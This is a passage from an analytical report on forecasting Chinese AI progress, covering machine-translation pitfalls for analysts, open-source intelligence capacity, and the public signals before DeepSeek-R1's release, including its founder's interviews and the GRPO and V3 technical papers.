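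The kinds of error matter more to an analyst than average scores. Omission is the worst because someone reading only the English cannot notice it. One model translated an article on tomato growing in Xinjiang into fluent English but shortened it, dropping a sentence's main point and several details. Zhao and colleagues found that models that reason at length before answering were especially prone to summarising instead of translating. Alibaba's Qwen3 lost nearly ten points with reasoning switched on. Li and colleagues found no such general penalty when they tested newer models on single sentences, so the problem may be limited to long texts or older models.

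Translations can also get common verbs wrong. In another article on tomatoes, a scientist said that researchers worldwide had worked out the genomes of 13 tomato species and that "we" now 掌握 (*zhangwo*) 11 of them. The verb can mean "master" or "have", and here it meant "have", but DeepSeek-V3 translated it as "mastered". Chinese companies use the same verb about their own technology. An English reader who reads that a firm has "mastered" a training method could credit the firm with more than the Chinese text does.

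Technical terms cause a different problem. Li and colleagues measured how often programs produced the expected English for a specialised term, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 65% of the time. The true figure is higher because the measure counts correct synonyms as misses. Across all the programs, accuracy was highest in science and technology because its terms have settled equivalents. But even a correct synonym can hide a source from an analyst who searches by keyword. Chinese engineers call a mixture of experts 混合专家, and if a program translates this as "hybrid expert model", which is fair, a search for "mixture of experts" will not find it.

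Analysts who rely on machine translation can miss how the points in a policy document connect. *Differentiating DeepSeek AI-generated translations from NMT translations and human translations* compared English versions of Chinese government white papers and found that the machine versions used fewer words such as "because", "but" and "therefore" than the human ones. Chinese often leaves these connections for the reader to infer, and human translators make them explicit. The study did not test accuracy, and editors had polished the human versions before publication, so it shows only a difference in style. Still, having fewer of these words can make it harder to tell whether a ministry is describing a problem or giving the reason for a new rule.

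### Interpretation

A translation can be correct word by word and still mislead. *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2026), CSET's translation of Chinese government guidelines on using AI models in public administration, opens by giving their purpose as to "deeply and thoroughly implement the decisions and deployments" of the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet. "Decisions and deployments" (决策部署) is a stock phrase for instructions from above and appears in documents on every subject. But engineers also use 部署, "deployment", for installing a model, so a newcomer could easily take the sentence to mean that the cabinet has already deployed AI models and is pushing hard for more.

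The same document uses the phrase "intelligentized" government services, and the translator has put the Chinese, 智能化, in brackets. The Chinese word is ordinary, and advertisers use it for refrigerators. English readers mostly know "intelligentized" from writing about the Chinese army and "intelligentized warfare", so it sounds more ominous to them than 智能化 does to a Chinese civil servant. The brackets let a reader who knows some Chinese recognize the ordinary word, but machine translation normally leaves them out.

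Models that read Chinese policy directly make similar mistakes. According to *PolicyLLM* (2026), they sometimes confuse *jiandu* (监督) with *jianguan* (监管). Both can be translated as "supervision", but *jianguan* is regulation by an authority with powers over an industry, while *jiandu* is broader oversight that the Party, the press or the public can also exercise. An AI company under new *jianguan* may need a licence, whereas new *jiandu* could mean only a telephone line for complaints. In another example, a model asked for the central idea of a policy on financial leasing chose "supply-side structural reform", a familiar slogan, although the text explicitly referred to the Belt and Road Initiative. Chinese policy papers are full of slogans, and a reader needs experience to tell which ones matter in a particular text.

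### Who does the reading

*Qingbao* (情报) also has two English meanings, "intelligence" and "information". In a 2021 CSET study, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang suggest that this may be one reason China and the United States treat public sources so differently. The linguistic explanation seems somewhat weak, because Chinese has another everyday word for information, *xinxi*, but their account clearly shows that the two countries differ in practice.

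China's system for following foreign science is based on statutes that go back to 1958. Hannas and Chang estimate that its staff numbers about 100,000, including collectors, analysts and field operatives at the national and local levels. Specialists in the relevant sciences do the work, and more than a dozen journals cover their methods. China's leaders use the results in national decisions, and the system helped China develop nuclear weapons. U.S. agencies, by contrast, use public sources mainly to help produce secret reports.

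The figure of 100,000 covers all of science, and part of the system's job is to transfer foreign technology to China, which takes more people than following the news. It is still large compared with the whole CIA, which has about 20,000 people, according to the journalist Tim Weiner in Michigan Public's *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026). Hannas and Chang recommended that the American government set up a national centre to analyse foreign science and technology.

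From 1974, anyone could subscribe to a daily selection of foreign news translated by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a branch of the CIA. FAS's *CIA Cuts Off Public Access to Its Translated News Reports* describes how the agency ended public access at the close of 2013. By then the service had become the Open Source Center. In October 2015 it took its present name, Open Source Enterprise, and moved into the CIA's new digital directorate, according to FAS's *Open Source Center (OSC) Becomes Open Source Enterprise (OSE)*. Morris wants the government to restore public access, perhaps through the Library of Congress. Outside government, CSET, a university centre, does part of this work. It employs translation specialists, publishes English versions of Chinese policy documents and maintains nearly 60 datasets.

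Congress has tried since 2025 to strengthen open-source work, so far without much result:

- The House Intelligence Committee put a set of reforms into its bill for fiscal 2026. In October 2025 companies that sell such intelligence, a professional association and several former officials wrote letters in support, according to Defense One (2025).
- The reforms did not survive the negotiations with the Senate. The final text became law on 18 December 2025 as part of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* gives the agencies no new instruction on open sources, though it does tell them to follow the directions in both committees' reports.
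- In summer 2026 the House committee tried again. Its new bill would make the director of national intelligence tell Congress how much each agency spends on open-source intelligence and how many people work on it full time, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The bill would also require a study of how AI could help. The Senate committee reported its own bill on 5 August.

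Hannas and Chang could estimate the size of China's staff from Chinese public documents, but the committee that oversees American intelligence still needs a law to get a headcount of the American staff.

In May 2025 the administration planned to cut about 1,200 posts at the CIA over several years, mostly by not replacing people who left, according to a *Washington Post* story reported by The Express Tribune (2025). The administration has also made cuts at the office of the director of national intelligence. It is unclear how many of the lost posts involved public sources or Chinese-language work.

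Interest in Chinese AI has meanwhile grown. *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), a hostile commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, spoke publicly about the agency's work in September 2026. He reportedly said that it was spying on China more broadly, and that information held by Chinese companies in fields such as AI could count as intelligence. Secret collection may be the only way to learn what a company keeps to itself, but reading what its engineers have already written on a public website costs less.

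### How much does it matter for AI?

Analysts who rely on translations miss less than the list of obstacles suggests, at least in research. The leading Chinese laboratories publish their main technical reports in English, including DeepSeek's on V3 and Alibaba's on Qwen3. The two tests of Chinese translation are also in English, although ByteDance and Tencent employees wrote them, and both teams put their data on sites that anyone can use. Analysts don't need translations of these sources, so if they miss something, they have chosen the wrong material or misinterpreted it. The access barriers don't affect most of the laboratories' own announcements either.

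Academic prose is among the easier kinds of text to translate. In *DiscoX*, nearly all the programs scored higher on academic papers than on other material. The gap was only one point for GPT-5 but ten for Qwen3 with reasoning off. Analysts who read Chinese have the clearest advantage with informal material and government policy, partly because they understand the text better and partly because they know where to look and whom to believe.

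It is still unclear how large that advantage is for forecasting, because the studies of translation measured something else. Zhao and colleagues and Li and colleagues graded translations. Zhu and Yin (2026), in *Faithful or evasive*, had eight Chinese and American models rank alternative English versions of 20 politically sensitive terms, to find out which style each model preferred. The test that the ALPAC committee cited, in which readers of raw machine output understood less, came closer, but it measured comprehension of physics texts. None of these studies compared the conclusions or forecasts of analysts who read Chinese documents with those of analysts who read translations. The argument for reading Chinese therefore rests on particular cases in which someone who could read it foresaw something that others did not.

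## What was public before DeepSeek-R1, and who noticed?

People who argue for reading Chinese sources usually cite DeepSeek. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the technique four months earlier with o1. According to the newsletter post *On DeepSeek's r1*, R1 was the first serious challenge to o1, though still slightly weaker. Anyone who read Chinese could have learned 21 months before R1's release that DeepSeek's parent company meant to build such models.

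### What Chinese readers could find out

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that trades using computer models. High-Flyer's assets passed 100 billion yuan in August 2021, and the industry called it and three rivals, Ubiquant, Minghong and Lingjun, the "four heavenly kings" (Xinmin Weekly, 2025). The fund also bought far more AI chips than trading required. It built one computing cluster, Firefly I, with 1,100 chips for about 200 million yuan, then a second with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 1 billion yuan. High-Flyer described both on its website and WeChat account, and the Chinese financial press was writing about the second by January 2021.

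*The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023) gives all of these figures except the press date, and it did more than any other article to explain the company before it was famous. It came out on 23 May 2023 in 暗涌 (Waves), a 36Kr publication, and contained the first public interview that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, had given in more than a decade in business. High-Flyer had announced in April that it would build large AI models. Liang told Yu that the aim was artificial general intelligence, and that the new company would do research rather than build applications and would publish most of its results. He was hiring mainly recent graduates. According to Caijing Eleven, another Chinese outlet that Yu cited, at most five companies in China had more than 10,000 of these chips, and High-Flyer was one of them.

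Yu published a second interview with Liang on 17 July 2024. In May DeepSeek had released its V2 model at such a low price that ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut theirs. Liang estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the world's best to get the same result. He said his problem was the American ban on advanced chips, never money. He also promised to keep releasing his models openly and said he had no short-term plans to raise funds. DeepSeek did publish R1's weights, and it took no outside investment until 2026.

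The most useful passage for a forecaster was Liang's answer to a question about his roadmap. He named three bets: mathematics and code, multimodality (models that handle images and other material besides text), and natural language itself. He compared mathematics and code to Go, because a program can check the answers and a model might therefore teach itself to a high level. DeepSeek trained R1 in a similar way, by letting it practise on problems with checkable answers. But Liang gave no dates for the three bets and did not mention a reasoning model, so a reader in July 2024 could not have known which would succeed first. In January 2025, a participant in a meeting of Chinese researchers and investors thought DeepSeek had given up on multimodality.

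### When it reached English

The table gives the earliest known English account of each item and how long before R1 it appeared.

| Item | In Chinese | In English | Delay | Time left before R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer announces that it will build large models | 11 April 2023 | 17 April 2023, Yicai Global | 6 days | 644 days |
| Liang's first interview | 23 May 2023 | 9 June 2024, a *Financial Times* profile covering similar ground | 383 days | 225 days |
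| High-Flyer's new research office in Beijing | 3 November 2023 | February 2025 | About 15 months | None |
| Liang's second interview | 17 July 2024 | Between 20 November and 31 December 2024 | 126–167 days | 20–61 days |

The last English date is a range because the translation of the interview, in *Deepseek* by the American newsletter ChinaTalk, has no date. It appeared between 20 November, when DeepSeek put online R1-Lite-Preview, an early version of R1 that the translation's introduction mentions, and 31 December, when ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024) quoted it. Even the shortest possible delay is about the same as the 128 days CSET took to translate a Chinese policy report. The delay happened because few people outside China thought a hedge fund's AI project deserved the effort, not because the interview was hard to translate.

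Another English version appeared on 27 January 2025, the day the market fell, and Fortune (2025) quoted it that day. *Interview with Deepseek Founder* credits it to An Yong (2025), but 暗涌 (*anyong*) is the name of the Chinese publication, and Yu Lili did the interview. Other translators call the publication "Waves" or "DarkWaves", so an analyst searching in English could take one interview for three. Even ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) dated the second interview to November 2024, four months too late and about when the translation came out.

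Western praise for DeepSeek also changed when it was translated into Chinese and back into English. In May 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in a newsletter that "Made in China" would "be a thing" for AI models, as it was for electric cars and drones. Yu rendered this in Chinese as a power that nobody could ignore, which ChinaTalk translated as "a force to be reckoned with". The research firm SemiAnalysis had called the V2 paper probably the best of the year "in terms of information and details shared", and Yu left out that qualification. English readers of the translation would have thought Silicon Valley was more impressed than it was.

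### Who was surprised

Nvidia's shares fell 18% on 27 January 2025, wiping out $589 billion, and recovered about 9% the next day, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Constellation Energy, which sells electricity to data centres, lost 20%. Investors could have acted sooner, because R1 had been out for a week and DeepSeek had published its English report on V3, the model underneath R1, 32 days before the fall. That report included the low training cost that caused much of the alarm, though the meaning of the figure is disputed. The fall is not strong evidence that investors were unaware of DeepSeek, because some probably knew about it and sold only when they saw others worrying that AI would need fewer chips.

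OpenAI's surprise is easier to examine because the company had made a forecast. Before the release of o1, OpenAI staff told senior American officials, including some on the National Security Council and at the Department of Energy, that they believed the company was four to six months ahead of its competitors. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's relations with the military and intelligence agencies, described the briefing at a conference in June 2025. She called DeepSeek's arrival five months after the briefing "jarring" for her company and for the government.

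The number was about right. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, and R1 followed 130 days later, a little over four months. DeepSeek's own preview came only ten weeks after OpenAI's, so if anything OpenAI had slightly overestimated its lead. Mulligan's team had not expected the first laboratory to catch up to be Chinese.

Officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations also said they were surprised, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*. Yet some Pentagon employees had reportedly been using DeepSeek's chatbot since the autumn. What the intelligence agencies knew is secret, so they may have had warnings that didn't reach senior officials. President Trump called R1 both a wake-up call for American industry and a positive development.

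Lazarus (2025), in *How DeepSeek’s millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek*, wrote on 29 January that Liang had been "a relatively unknown figure" until the week before. Liang had given only two interviews about DeepSeek, according to Sun (2025) in *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?*, so reporters around the world spent the following weeks quoting conversations that were six and twenty months old.

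Plenty of English speakers had been following the company all the same:

- SemiAnalysis and Clark both wrote about V2 within days of its release in May 2024.
- A Bloomberg columnist reported in June 2024 that DeepSeek's coding model had impressed engineers worldwide. Institutional Investor ran a commentary after R1 that collected this and similar reports, along with more than ten research papers and a long trail of posts on Reddit, to argue that nobody should have been caught off guard.
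- A contributor to the discussion forum The Motte covered DeepSeek at length that summer in *The state of open-source LLMs as of summer 2024*.
- Charles Ferguson, a technology investor, pointed out in the Taipei Times that the *New York Times* had run a headline in July 2024 about China closing the AI gap.

These people were mostly engineers and AI specialists who had used the models or read the papers in English, and few of them needed Chinese. But the translated interview led at least one reader to reconsider. This reader had told ChinaTalk in October 2023 that China would lag for a while, and later commented under the interview, evidently before R1, that this view now needed rethinking.

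Knowing Chinese did not prevent surprise either. Schneider and colleagues wrote that the AI community in China rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024. They were probably exaggerating, since V2 had forced China's biggest technology companies into a price war, but Xinmin Weekly also dated the company's real breakthrough to that month. Liang said in 2023 that many of the venture capitalists he had approached were put off by his plan to do research first and make money later. Chinese investors could read everything High-Flyer had published and question Liang in person, and many still declined to invest.

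### The signs that analysts proposed afterwards

Two articles written after R1 list signs that should have given DeepSeek away. The Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'* draws on Chinese company records and government notices. Its main signs are official recognition, closeness to leading research institutes and a network of affiliated companies. The Cipher Brief's article relies on the Chinese profiles of 2023, DeepSeek's Beijing office and Hangzhou's AI policies. Both cite real facts that were public before R1. A note to the Jamestown article gives the number of companies that received two of the official labels, but the article does not discuss how those numbers affect the labels' value as a warning. The Cipher Brief gives no such counts.

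The first label Jamestown lists is national "high-tech enterprise", which the Ministry of Science and Technology gave a High-Flyer company in 2020 and again in 2023. Companies with this status get tax breaks and other support, so many apply. In Zhejiang, Hangzhou's province, 8,463 companies received it in 2020 and 13,191 in 2023. An analyst who spent one hour on each company in the 2023 list would need more than six years of full-time work to finish, and the list describes High-Flyer as a financial technology firm. The second award adds almost no information, because the certificate lasts three years and High-Flyer was renewing it. The label separates technology companies from restaurants and clothing factories, but does little to distinguish one technology company from another.

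A second label, from the Hangzhou government, went to High-Flyer and 1,273 other small and medium-sized companies. The rarest official sign Jamestown cites is that DeepSeek's Beijing company was one of thirty organisations drafting a national standard on automated decisions that use personal information. The list is short, but an analyst would have had to know beforehand which of China's many standards to look at, and this one has little to do with building large models. Jamestown dates the plan to 21 March 2023, but the Beijing company did not exist until May. Somebody must have added it later, so it is impossible to say how much warning the list gave.

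Location is a better sign than the labels, but still a loose one. Jamestown emphasises DeepSeek's presence in Zhongguancun, a Beijing district with many universities and technology companies. Five of the seven developers introduced in section 1 have their headquarters in Beijing or Hangzhou, so an analyst who watched only those two cities would have caught most of the important laboratories, along with most of the unimportant ones. High-Flyer's office building alone had Google, Intel, an Alibaba subsidiary and the investment arm of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as tenants. Some Chinese forum users suspected a tie to the academy because one of its institutes is on the same street, but Jamestown found no evidence for this.

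The Cipher Brief gives more weight to the office's size, repeating the description of its 1,950 square metres as "massive". The office is roughly a quarter the size of a football pitch. At ten square metres per person, it would hold about 200 people, which suggests a serious research team but is quite ordinary for a Chinese technology company.

Hangzhou's "computing vouchers" were a misleading clue. The city offered to reimburse AI developers for up to 250 million yuan a year of computing costs, and The Cipher Brief suggests that this should have drawn analysts to local companies. But the vouchers are most useful to firms that rent computing power, and High-Flyer stood out because it already owned so much. Its second cluster cost four times the programme's yearly maximum.

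The remaining sign is the chips. Each row below treats this sign as a list and shows how much of the list is High-Flyer or DeepSeek.

| Sign | Companies that had it | Share that High-Flyer or DeepSeek makes up |
|---|---|---|
| National "high-tech enterprise" award, Zhejiang, 2023 | 13,191 | 0.008% |
| Hangzhou award for small and medium-sized companies | 1,274 | 0.08% |
| Drafting the 2023 standard | 30 | 3% |
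| One of the four leading quant funds | 4 | 25% |
| More than 10,000 AI chips, May 2023 | 5 at most | 20% or more |

The last two lists are short enough to be useful, and only the last has an obvious connection to what DeepSeek went on to do. In 2023, many people in the industry thought a company needed at least 10,000 A100s to train a large model from scratch, and High-Flyer was the only company outside the technology giants that had that many. The exact number of chips DeepSeek used later is disputed, but High-Flyer would have been far ahead of any other newcomer regardless.

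### How much of this is hindsight?

Any company looks unique if one describes it in enough detail. The description "a Hangzhou hedge fund with an office in Zhongguancun, a government label and a founder from Zhejiang University" fits exactly one company, but an analyst could describe a company that failed just as precisely. The Cipher Brief admits to "20/20 hindsight". Jamestown predicts that the next such event will probably come from a company with a similar network of helpful affiliations. That forecast can hardly fail, because almost every Chinese AI company of any size has ties to a university, a local government or a larger firm.

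A company's profile is a weaker sign the more companies that fit it produced nothing notable, and that number depends heavily on the profile. Three of the four quant funds had released no prominent general-purpose model by the time R1 came out, so "large quant fund" gave one hit and three false alarms. Announcing a model was an even weaker sign in 2023. That June, *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days* (Lin, 2023) described many Chinese companies with similar models that had got no further than launch events.

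The short list of chip owners did better. Yu named only High-Flyer, and her translator gave Baidu as an example of the others. The rest were probably Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. If so, four of the five are among today's leading developers, and only Baidu, which has fallen behind them, comes close to a false alarm. Five cases are too few to support a percentage. They are also not fully independent, because analysts were already watching the large technology companies and the list gave them only one new name.

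But Yu published that name, and the reason for it, 608 days before R1. She wrote in May 2023 that, judging by computing power alone, High-Flyer had been able to train its own ChatGPT before the big companies could. This is better evidence against the charge of hindsight than anything in the two later articles. It would have justified adding DeepSeek to a list of companies to watch, which takes almost no effort, but not predicting that DeepSeek would be the first to catch up with o1, since the same chips could have produced a mediocre model or a good trading system.

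The evidence improved a year later. In May 2024, V2 showed that DeepSeek could design a competitive model and run it cheaply, and by July the company was one of only seven Chinese startups that Yu counted in the field. The seven almost certainly included Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, which are all still important, so being one of them was much stronger evidence than being in Lin's crowd. Then, 61 days before R1, DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview online, a working reasoning model that anyone could try, and ChinaTalk reported that it beat o1 on several tests. This was by far the strongest warning, and people could notice it without reading Chinese.

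It is unclear how much of this applies to the next company. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, a conversation recorded after R1, one speaker advised most people to hesitate before drawing a larger pattern from such an unusual company. The one sign that worked, a cluster of 10,000 chips, is already much less useful because many more companies would now meet that threshold. In 2023 a cluster of that size put a company among the top five in China, but by September 2026 DeepSeek alone was reportedly planning a data centre with 160,000 Huawei chips.

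## What do research papers show before a model appears?

DeepSeek had published most of the methods behind R1, all in English, before it released the model. The hard part was knowing enough about machine learning to see which of many new methods would matter.

### How to read a technical report

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives figures for the model's design, training computation, data and test scores.

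V3 is a mixture of experts, so the number to look for in its design is the active parameters. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. V3 has 671 billion of them, but in most layers a router picks 8 of 256 blocks of parameters, called experts, for each token, and one more expert always takes part. Only 37 billion parameters work on any one token. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token of training text. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

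6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

An analyst who used the total number of parameters would get a figure 18 times too high.

Laboratories usually report training computation in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one AI chip working for an hour. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip for the Chinese market. The cost of $5.576 million is those hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek noted that this covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. It also reported reserving 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data between chips, which suggests that slow connections were a serious constraint.

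DeepSeek did not list V3's data sources, but it disclosed that the model's training text had a larger share of mathematics and code than V2's, which in hindsight was a clue to R1.

Technical reports often include ablation studies, in which engineers train two versions of a small model that differ in one feature. DeepSeek tested training a model to predict two tokens ahead instead of one. With this technique, one test model's coding score rose from 44.5 to 53.7, while its general knowledge score fell from 67.5 to 66.6. Results like these help a forecaster guess which features a laboratory will keep.

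Outsiders can check some of the claims and not others:

| Claim about V3 | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| 671 billion parameters, 37 billion active | All of it, by downloading the weights |
| Test scores | The scores, by running the model, but not whether test questions were in the training data |
| 14.8 trillion tokens of training text | Nothing directly |
| 2.788 million GPU hours | Whether the figure fits the design and the amount of data |
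| $5.576 million | The multiplication, and whether $2 an hour is a realistic rent |

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made the check in the fourth row. Its formulas predicted about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to what DeepSeek reported, and it concluded that V3 follows the known relationship between size, data and computation. This is good evidence that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with one another. It can't rule out that the company understated both the data and the hours, because the formulas use DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of data.

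American companies often publish less. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training time for some of their largest models. Epoch AI estimates the computation used to train such models from what it knows about the chips or, failing that, from test scores. An outsider may therefore know more about how a Chinese company trained its best model than about how its American rivals trained theirs.

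### From DeepSeekMath to R1

The earliest relevant paper, from February 2024, introduced a small model for mathematics and a new method of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model writes an answer, a program scores it, and the algorithm makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. The standard algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the score, so that it can judge whether an answer did better than expected.

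Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, got rid of the second model. Their method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here *G* is the number of answers, *r*ᵢ is the score of answer *i*, std is the standard deviation, and *A*ᵢ determines how strongly the algorithm should encourage or discourage that answer. Suppose the model gives one correct answer, which scores 1, and three wrong ones, which score 0. The correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the questions must be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. The full method also limits how much one update can change the model and penalises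 the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

GRPO modestly raised the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. Its score on a Chinese school test rose from 84.6% to 88.8%, although all the training questions were in English. Much of the model's strength came instead from training on 120 billion tokens of mathematical web text. Even before reinforcement learning or any training on worked solutions, the 7-billion-parameter model had beaten a Google model 77 times its size on MATH.

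Shao and colleagues also had the model try each question many times, and found that GRPO did not raise the share of questions it answered correctly at least once. It only made the correct answer more likely to be the most common one. They concluded that GRPO seemed to make the model more reliable at what it could already do rather than add fundamental ability. A careful reader in February 2024 could reasonably have decided that GRPO was just an efficient way to gain a few points.

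DeepSeek-V2 followed in May 2024, and DeepSeek also trained it with GRPO. The method had moved from a specialised side project to the company's main model within three months, which was a better sign than the original scores. V2 was a mixture of experts with 236 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active. It also introduced multi-head latent attention, a compressed form of attention. Attention is the step in which a model consults earlier text, and it normally keeps two sets of numbers, called keys and values, in memory for every earlier token in every layer. A long conversation can fill a chip's memory. DeepSeek's method stores one short summary of both sets and expands it when needed. With V3's dimensions, standard attention would store 32,768 numbers per token and layer (128 parallel "heads" × 128 numbers × 2), while the compressed version stores 576, about 57 times fewer. Many competitors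 already had simpler ways to shrink this memory, so the advantage over them was smaller.

V3 used the same two techniques on a larger scale. In DeepSeek's own evaluation, it beat Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest well-known open-weight model at the time, on most tests. Llama 3.1 uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, eleven times as many as V3. DeepSeek published the V3 report on 26 December 2024 and mentioned in it that an internal model called DeepSeek-R1 had written some of V3's training examples. DeepSeek released a model under that name 25 days later.

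For R1, DeepSeek first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO to the basic version of V3, which had not yet been trained to answer questions. R1-Zero was shown no worked solutions by humans. A program gave it a score of 1 if its final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known solution and 0 otherwise, plus a reward for using the right format. During training, the model wrote more than five million answers. The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 of the 30 problems to 23. R1 went through further stages that made its answers more readable, and it scored 79.8%.

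Training with GRPO raised DeepSeekMath's score on MATH by about five points and R1-Zero's score on AIME by 62. The tests differ, and so did the training. R1-Zero had a much stronger starting model, a simple rule in place of a trained reward model, and answers of up to 65,536 tokens, compared with 1,024 for DeepSeekMath. The extra length let the model check its work and start again. Nobody could have predicted the larger gain from the GRPO formula, and GRPO may not even have been essential. DeepSeek later found that PPO nearly matched it after careful tuning, so GRPO mainly saved memory and effort.

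| Paper | Published | What it contributed to R1 | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | February 2024 | GRPO | About 11 months |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | Compressed attention, GRPO in a general model | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | The starting model, and R1's name | 25 days |

These lead times overstate how useful the papers were for forecasting, because the table includes only papers that turned out to matter. GRPO was one of five training methods that Shao and colleagues compared, and other laboratories were publishing their own methods. Nobody has counted how many such methods led to nothing, so there is no base rate. A reader of DeepSeekMath could have forecast that DeepSeek would keep working on reinforcement learning for mathematics, but not that it would build a rival to o1, which OpenAI did not show until September.

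Another sign in the papers was easier to spot. DeepSeek's general models were improving very quickly at competition mathematics. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists AIME scores of 4.6% for the May 2024 version of V2, 16.7% for V2.5 in September and 39.2% for V3, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. By the end of December, before R1 was out, a reader could see that DeepSeek's models were unusually good at this kind of mathematics.

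The other sign is continuity of authors. DeepSeekMath has eleven authors, all of whom are on R1's author list, nine of them among its 18 core contributors. The first three listed had been interns, and one of them, Peiyi Wang, later showed with one other person that the R1-Zero approach worked. An analyst can't know in advance which intern will matter, but can easily check whether a team stays together and gets a larger model to work with. DeepSeek still publishes methods separately from its models, as in the mHC and Engram papers of early 2026.

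Reports can also state plans. DeepSeek wrote that R1 had improved little at software engineering because testing each answer took so long, and that future versions would address this. A forecaster can record such a plan and its date, and later score it as a hit or a false alarm.

### What counting papers shows

Reading papers this closely takes a specialist, so many studies count them. Stanford HAI and its website have recent figures:

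| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI publications, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of AI publications whose country is known, 2024 | 29% | 12% |
| Share of citations to AI publications, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 35 | 59 |

The second row is recalculated without the 39% of publications for which the database gives no country. The last row uses the revised counts on Stanford HAI's website. The printed report had 30 and 50, nearly the same ratio. China also contributed to 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

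*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) finds a much higher share for China in the same database, nearly 36% in 2025. Most of the difference arises because Hung counts only papers with a known country, about half of the total. Hung also divides credit for joint papers between countries, defines AI differently and covers a later, still incomplete year. Two careful studies can therefore differ by a factor of two, and a change of a few points from one year to the next may reflect only a change in the database.

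China's lead does not seem to come only from Chinese researchers citing one another. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) examined citations from other countries and joint papers with foreign authors across nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. China was behind the United States and the European Union on both in the 1990s. According to the study, it now rivals them and will probably overtake them.

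A forecaster cannot tell from any of this when a Chinese laboratory will catch up. By Hung's count, China passed the United States in share of AI papers in 2005–06, about 19 years before R1, yet it still trailed in models in March 2026. The best American model then had 1,503 points on a leaderboard, 2.7% more than ByteDance's best, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). If the scale works like chess ratings, as such leaderboards usually do, users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

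Both can be true mainly because papers and models come from different kinds of institutions. Universities wrote 68% of AI papers in 2024 and companies 11%, but companies made 92% of the notable models of 2025. Much of China's research comes from universities and state institutes that don't train frontier models, and a good paper on medical imaging counts as much as one on language models. American models have also generally used more computation, although this is hard to confirm for recent ones. The American paper count is probably also too low. Hung notes that many leading researchers have moved from universities to companies, whose work is less likely to appear in the database.

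Paper counts are also too coarse to reveal what a single company is doing. The database contains about 258,000 AI publications for 2024, and the three DeepSeek papers from that year that led to R1 would be about 0.001% of them. Citations identify the important papers, but usually too late. By October 2025, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) described GRPO as popular, partly because of R1's success, so a forecaster waiting for citations would have missed R1's release. Hung calls publications a leading indicator, but tests only whether some publication and citation series help to predict others, not whether any of them predicts a model.

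Stanford HAI counts only publications in English, and there seems to be no recent count that includes Chinese-language journals. Adding them would raise China's share of publications, perhaps by a lot. If they contributed a hypothetical 50,000 AI papers a year, China's share in the first row would rise from 18% to 31%. Its share of citations would probably change much less, because few foreign researchers cite papers in Chinese. The correction hardly matters for forecasting frontier models, since the leading laboratories publish their main reports in English. Chinese journals are more useful for studying university groups and state institutes, and for finding out who works with whom.

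### CSET's list of 2022

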